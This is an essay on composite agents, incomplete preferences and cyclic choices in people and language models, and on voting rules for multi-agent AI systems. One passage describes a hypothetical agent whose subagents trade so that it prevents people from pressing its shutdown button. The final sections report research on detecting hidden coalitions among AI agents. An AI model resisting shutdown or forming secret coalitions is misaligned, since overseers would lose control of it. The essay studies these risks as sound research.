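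The dispute is part of a wider one about what an agent loses by not maximising utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. It doesn't imply that an agent will lose anything by violating them. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and argues that it is false in general. Gustafsson, by contrast, finds the money-pump argument for completeness compelling.

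The answer depends largely on whether a pump has to force the agent to lose. An agent that can't rank A against B may swap A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A. Its preferences allow this loss but don't require it, so the agent can avoid it by remembering that it gave up A. A composite can likewise use a plan to settle a choice that its procedure leaves open, and nobody has to enforce that plan. But a plan that goes against cyclic preferences still has the enforcement problem that the upfront pump exposed.

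### Petersen's result and what it means for a composite

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned this defence of incomplete preferences into theorems. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never chooses to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. His main condition on preferences is strong acyclicity, which rules out any cycle with at least one strict preference. Preferences satisfy this condition exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of them.

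Even a short-sighted agent with such preferences is unexploitable when there is no uncertainty, provided it chooses sensibly among the options it can rank. To make the agent opportunistic as well, Petersen adds a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent sets aside the available plans that its preferences rule out. It then picks any remaining plan that was not strictly worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. The rule never requires the agent to choose something it likes less. Petersen proves that an agent that follows the rule and reasons backwards from the last choice avoids dominated plans, even under uncertainty.

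The one-issue composite meets Petersen's condition if we treat its accepted moves as its preferences. These moves contain no cycle, and U is a complete ranking that agrees with them. If the composite also allows the unanimous package, the moves form a cycle, so no complete ranking can agree with all of them.

However, Petersen's guarantee depends on which preferences we attribute to the composite. If we infer them from the moves it accepts, the composite at (0, 0, 0) has passed up nothing it prefers, because it has reached the median on every issue, even though every subagent would prefer another available outcome. If we instead count only unanimous preferences as the composite's own, (0, 0, 0) is dominated and Petersen's rule would avoid it, but the composite would then need a procedure that lets the subagents choose packages.

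Petersen also asks whether his rule would gradually complete an agent's preferences, since the agent's earlier choices limit its later ones. He argues that the rule doesn't do this if the agent understands the whole sequence of choices from the start, because every acceptable plan was open to the agent when it chose. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off towards the water.

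If the agent discovers new choices along the way, some of its gaps can close. Petersen proves a limit on this when there are no chance events and options fall into classes, so that two options are comparable only if they belong to the same class. At least one option from each class then remains open, however many choices the agent faces. An agent with three such classes might settle on the best option in each but would never have to rank those three.

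Wentworth objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete, and that this later behaviour is what matters. The objection applies to Thornley's shutdown proposal, in which an agent should have no preference between futures that differ in when it is shut down, so that it won't spend resources to influence the shutdown button. Wentworth represented such an agent as two subagents, one that prefers the button pressed and one that prefers it unpressed. If they could trade, the agent might press the button when that was worth a lot to one subagent and prevent people from pressing it when that was worth a lot to the other. Petersen replied that the proposal includes further conditions on how the agent chooses, and that his own results don't depend on subagents.

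*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, published in 2025, offers another reason to keep such gaps.

In that paper's model, a machine with several utility functions takes no action when they conflict. Deferring to a fully rational overseer is then never a dominated choice, but this isn't guaranteed if the overseer's rationality is limited.

The main difficulty for a composite is that Thornley's and Petersen's agents each have a single set of preferences, while a committee has members who act on their own. Suppose John and David both know that they will be offered pepperoni if they accept anchovy. A single agent with their combined preferences would give up mushroom. But once John and David had anchovy, David would veto pepperoni, leaving John with his least favourite topping. John foresees this and vetoes anchovy, so they keep mushroom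 although both prefer pepperoni. Even though they can look ahead, they need a contract that binds David to accept pepperoni.

Petersen distinguishes a group of subagents from a single agent with incomplete preferences, and he regards collusion between subagents as the first major obstacle to building such an agent from a group. A designer who wants a composite to keep the gaps in its preferences would therefore have to prevent these contracts, even though they could help its subagents escape outcomes like (0, 0, 0).

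## Evidence from people and AI systems

A single person's choices can also form a cycle, sometimes exactly as the votes of subagents would. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Each partner did best on a different criterion.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
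| Partner Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Partner Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

If each criterion had one vote, X would beat Y on intelligence and wealth, Y would beat Z on intelligence and looks, and Z would beat X on looks and wealth. Seventeen of the 62 students had this cycle in their choices, and none had the reverse cycle. Among the students who chose consistently, the largest group (21) ranked the partners by intelligence.

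According to May, the 17 students picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. But random variation could produce similar numbers. Among all the students, 39 chose X over Y, 57 chose Y over Z and 33 chose Z over X. If every student had made each choice independently, with probabilities matching those totals, we would expect about 19 cycles in the observed direction and about one in the other. To distinguish a cyclic preference from an unsteady one, researchers have to ask the same person the same question many times.

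### Real cycles or changing minds

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky found circular preferences in students choosing between pairs of gambles. Across his five gambles, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He picked eight students out of 18 because a first session suggested they might choose in circles, and he showed them each pair 20 times. They tended to take the larger prize when the chances of winning were nearly the same, but the better chance when the chances were far apart. Small steps towards larger prizes therefore led to a gamble they tended to like less than the one they had started from.

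Majority voting by criteria can't explain this cycle. There are only two criteria, and they disagree about every pair of gambles, so every vote would tie. A simple rule explains it better: ignore small differences in the chance of winning, and otherwise choose the gamble with the better chance.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that Tversky's data didn't establish cyclic preferences. Tversky looked for cycles in what each person chose more than half the time, but these can arise the way Condorcet's cycle does, with one person's rankings at different moments in place of different voters' rankings. Someone whose ranking is ABC, BCA or CAB equally often chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, without ever having a cyclic preference.

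Regenwetter and his co-authors tested whether people's choices could come from transitive rankings. A transitive ranking can include at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if a person's choices always come from some transitive ranking, the frequencies of those three preferences can add up to at most 2. The researchers reanalyzed Tversky's results and ran a new experiment with 18 people, and nearly all the data were consistent with this limit. Michael Birnbaum objected that their statistics treat repeated choices as independent, which may be wrong if people's preferences drift or they remember earlier answers. The dispute is partly about statistics, but it has made Tversky's evidence for cycles look much weaker.

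The same sum can distinguish two kinds of composite. If the three subagents with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB vote on every pair, the composite's choices always form a cycle and the frequencies add up to 3. If the composite instead draws one subagent at random to decide each pair, the frequencies add up to 2. May's pooled figures give 129/62, or about 2.08, which is too close to 2 to support a conclusion.

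### Cycles in language models

Developers often use a language model to compare other models' answers in pairs. *AlpacaEval*, a common benchmark, compares each model with a fixed baseline, which makes sense only if the judge's preferences are transitive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that they sometimes aren't, so a model's rank can depend on the baseline. Whoever picks the baseline then has some of an agenda setter's power, even with only one judge. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 showed significant non-transitivity as a judge, and that an earlier attempt to fix the problem with six prompt templates had helped only a little.

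Models can also be inconsistent in their own choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of items from four lists of 50. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. The study presented every pair to each model repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings.

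Chawla and colleagues' main measure includes violations that aren't cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it had a single ordering and made random errors of the same kind on every item, it would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Choosing A only 60% of the time would be a violation but not a cycle. In nearly every combination of model and task, they found larger violations than a single noisy ordering could explain. Holding the wording and order of the options fixed didn't remove them.

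Some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

They then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings, drawn at random. This model usually predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ordering, and often better. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is lower when a few orderings account for most of the answers.

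| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

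The highest estimates of the number of orderings are the least certain, because the method became less reliable with five orderings in tests on artificial data. Four of the 28 fits also converged poorly. Multiple orderings can't fully explain the violations of the single-ordering test, since Gemma 4 31B still violated it on tasks where the fitted model found only one ordering.

A model can use several orderings without having several sets of values. Four of the seven models seemed to use several orderings to rank cities by population, even though only one ranking is correct. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one.

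Models seem to be more consistent about money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that they rarely produced cycles when choosing among risky options. These studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't show whether cycles are becoming rarer. Even the results for the two Gemma models are mixed, since the newer one had fewer orderings than the older one for moral dilemmas but more for jokes.

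### Why a cycle doesn't prove there are subagents

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority voting can reproduce any pattern of strict preferences. For each pair in which an agent prefers a to b, we add two imaginary subagents. The first ranks a, then b, then the remaining alternatives. The second ranks the remaining alternatives in the reverse order, then a, then b. Both prefer a to b, and their votes cancel out on every other pair. For 50 alternatives, this takes 2,450 subagents. Because some set of subagents would fit whatever the agent did, finding a set that fits is no evidence that the agent contains those subagents.

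A small committee is better evidence if it predicts new choices, so Chawla and colleagues tested their model on unseen pairs. In their model, a single ordering determines each comparison, as under a random ballot, so the result supports a model that switches between orderings more than one that takes majority votes. They claim only that language models behave "as if" preference orderings generated their choices, without proposing a particular mechanism.

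We could test for voting more directly by changing how strongly the criteria differ without changing their rankings. In May's experiment, making Z far richer would leave the wealth ranking at Z, X, Y. Y would still beat Z on two of the three criteria, but someone who adds up the three qualities might switch to Z. A student who never switched would be choosing as a majority vote would, though this still wouldn't show that intelligence, looks and wealth are agents.

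Consistent choices don't prove that an agent has no internal disagreement either. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give each answer a score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that such scores can represent preferences exactly when the preferences are transitive. If the people comparing the answers form a majority cycle, the reward model's scores can't represent it. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI agents without forcing one ranking on such a group. It uses a form of maximal lottery for each task or prompt and treats every agent with a positive probability in the lottery as a winner.

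### Theories of composite AI agents

Some researchers treat AI agents as composites for theoretical reasons, whether or not the agents' choices form cycles. In Richard Ngo's version, which he calls coalitional agency, an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate and may have subagents of their own. The subagents can't foresee every decision they will face, so Ngo expects them to bargain over procedures rather than outcomes. They might give each subagent sole responsibility for one type of decision, pick a subagent at random to decide, vote between two options, or let one subagent choose which other subagent decides. Ngo looks for procedures in which honest participation is every subagent's best strategy. In a fuller version, the subagents would bet on predictions, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values.

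Giving each subagent sole control over one type of decision resembles a jurisdiction, except that the other subagents can't vote on it. How well this works depends on how far the subagents that make the decisions also bear the costs. In the spatial example with three projects, if each subagent controls the project it wants, the composite spends one unit on each. Every subagent is then about 1.41 from its ideal point, compared with 1 if the composite spent nothing. In the pork-barrel example, where each project is worth more than it costs, the same arrangement gives each subagent a net gain of 1.

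Ngo's earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, assumes that subagents understand their situation and act to protect their interests. Ngo finds this plausible for large parts of an AI, such as a whole worldview, but less plausible the smaller the part. The essay also suggests clear boundaries between subagents' responsibilities, because an agent may work badly if every part has a say in everything. One commenter thought subagents would compete to get around such boundaries and might find better compromises if all of them could weigh in. A germaneness rule involves the same tradeoff, since it blocks helpful packages as well as harmful ones.

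In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit wants a mathematical theory in which the whole is the same kind of thing as its parts. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also cover conflicts between the whole and its parts, including cases where the whole gains power at their expense. For now, Kulveit counts a group as an agent if describing it as having beliefs and goals helps to predict what it does.

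A composite that votes on one issue at a time comes close to meeting this demand when it acts on a utility function, as its subagents do. But the voting model gives it only preferences, and doesn't explain how it could have beliefs of its own or treat its subagents well.

The model of Lee and colleagues fits Kulveit's demand better, because the whole and its parts are all probability distributions. Their model combines the subagents by logarithmic pooling. It raises each subagent's probability for an outcome to the power of that subagent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to 1. Linear pooling takes a weighted average instead. A subagent gains from joining if its expected utility, again measured by log probability, is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

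Suppose two subagents have equal weights and share a favourite outcome, F, but disagree about whether outcome G or outcome H is more likely. By symmetry, both have the same expected utility in the last column.

| | F | G | H | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 |
| Subagent 2 alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.358 |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 |
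| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 |

Logarithmic pooling helps both subagents because it gives little probability to any outcome that either of them thinks very unlikely, which leaves more for F. Linear pooling is like letting a randomly chosen subagent decide, so each sometimes gets an outcome it strongly dislikes. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never help one subagent without hurting another.

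The third outcome is necessary because, with only two, the pooled probability of each lies between the two subagents' own probabilities. If the subagents share a favourite, its pooled probability is lower than the one the more confident subagent gave it. If their favourites differ, each favourite's pooled probability is lower than the one its supporter gave it.

Even with more outcomes, some groups of subagents have no set of weights that benefits every member. When a subagent gains by joining, its own parts may still lose. So in any theory with more than two levels, giving each member of a composite a veto doesn't protect the members' parts.

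These theorems don't show that a neural network contains agents. Lee and colleagues prove that we can divide any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability into as many different components as we like. As with McGarvey's committees, such a division always exists, so we learn nothing about the network by finding one. They acknowledge that the components need not correspond to identifiable circuits or personalities.

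The objection is more serious for structure-induced equilibrium than for pooling, which only needs components with probabilities. Jurisdictions need subagents that can make proposals, and foresighted voting needs subagents that can predict one another's votes. The work of Chawla and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues doesn't show that parts of a language model can do either.

### Legislative rules for several AI agents

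Much of this objection doesn't apply to a system that runs several AI agents, because separate agents with their own instructions can actually make proposals and vote. The table lists ways legislative rules might carry over to such a system, but these are analogies, and each can break down.

| Rule | Possible counterpart | Where the analogy breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Only the database agent may propose changes to the database | The agent can make changes without a vote |
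| Germaneness rule | A program discards amendments that touch files outside the original proposal | A change to one file requires a change to another |
| Status quo last | The winning draft must beat the current version in a final vote | One judge model makes all the comparisons, so there is no vote |
| Gatekeeping | A reviewing agent decides which plans come to a vote | The reviewer acts after the vote, which makes it a veto |

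The germaneness rule may be the hardest to transfer. Software often has linked parts, like the file format and program that the earlier composite could only replace together, so a rule that confines each proposal to one file could block many useful changes.

Some votes among AI agents are unstable because the agents change their answers, not because of a majority cycle, which can occur even when nobody changes their mind. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), three agents answer a problem with 17, 17 and 13, and the majority later shifts to 13. Jurisdictions wouldn't help here, but a better rule for when to stop might.

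### AI agents that propose and vote

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had three copies of a language model represent different groups, each instructed to get the most points for its own group. One copy, the sole proposer, made a single final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

A test with GPT-4.1 compared majority rule and unanimity in 12 games with conflicting interests. Each game had two versions, so there were 24 outcomes per rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and each left some group worse off than under its fallback. Only two offers passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. This fits the theory of a sole proposer, who needs only one other vote under majority rule and can ignore the third agent.

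A larger experiment used Qwen3-Next-80B under unanimity. In one game, the agents had these options:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan the second agent requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The proposer offered the plan that would have given it 77 points, but the requesting agent voted no and everyone got the fallback. If the proposer had looked ahead, it would have offered the other compromise and received 57 points.

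This mistake was common. In each of 60 games, the agent at risk of losing points requested a plan that would have helped all three groups, but the proposer offered such a plan in only six. A second copy of the proposer, which could also see how many groups each plan would help, offered one in 31 games. Random choice would have produced about 30, because two of the four options in each game helped all three groups. The proposer offered the compromise that was best for itself in only two games without the counts and 14 with them.

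The voters did much better than the proposer. They passed all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the agent that stood to lose rejected each of the other 83. Theories of agenda power usually assume that the proposer can predict the votes. Here the votes were predictable, but the proposer often failed to take them into account, so its sole right to make offers hurt its own group along with the rest. Fuad Ali used the same model in all three roles and allowed only one final offer, so the results might differ with a mix of models or longer bargaining.

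*AgentCity* (2026) proposes a constitution for AI agents, with separate powers and a fixed path from proposal through deliberation to approval. It draws on the GEDI study, in which voting rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists gave more accurate group decisions than plurality voting. GEDI's agents voted sincerely on fixed benchmark questions, so the study didn't test strategic voting.

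No published experiment seems to have given AI agents preferences with a known majority cycle and then tested whether jurisdictions, a germaneness rule or a fixed voting order stops the cycle. Researchers could run a fairly simple version by giving three agents the rankings from the example with the project and the tool, and changing only which agent may propose what. The theory predicts different stable outcomes under some assignments of proposal rights and endless cycling under others.

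### Deals and hidden coalitions

Researchers running such an experiment would also have to check for vote trading, since agents can trade votes across issues without breaking a germaneness rule. In *NomicLaw* (2025), language-model agents proposed rules, argued for them and voted. On average, they changed whom they voted for in 58% of rounds. Groups that all used the same model showed more tit-for-tat voting than mixed groups, which switched coalitions more.

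A lasting coalition can be worse for the outvoted agent than a shifting one. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulated a society that elected a tax planner by majority vote each year. In one run with three agents, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. The voluntary rule in the repeated pork-barrel game depended on no player being sure of a place in the next majority. These two agents seem to have been sure of theirs, so they would have had little reason to keep such a rule.

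Votes alone may not reveal a deal, because agents with similar preferences vote alike without any agreement. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) instead measure how much one agent's internal state reveals about another's, then divide the agents where these connections are weakest.

In one test, 12 small agents learned to coordinate in three groups, and two swapped groups partway through. Rewards dipped and soon recovered, but the agents' internal states showed the new groups in all five runs. In another test, agents learned separately to copy a fixed pattern for their group. They agreed with their group 98.4% of the time although they had never interacted. Methods based only on behaviour found three coalitions, while the method based on internal states correctly found none.

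Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it read about four people in two teams. The model's internal states reflected the teams, but when the team labels contradicted who was working together, those states matched the labels. The test examined how one model represents other people's teams, so it doesn't show that the model itself contains coalitions, but it does suggest that official roles could hide a secret partnership.

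None of these agents voted, so using the method to detect vote trades would be a new application. When Berg and colleagues gave the same inputs to the agents that had learned separately, the internal method found false coalitions too. They avoided this by giving each agent different inputs, but agents that vote together normally have to read the same proposals.
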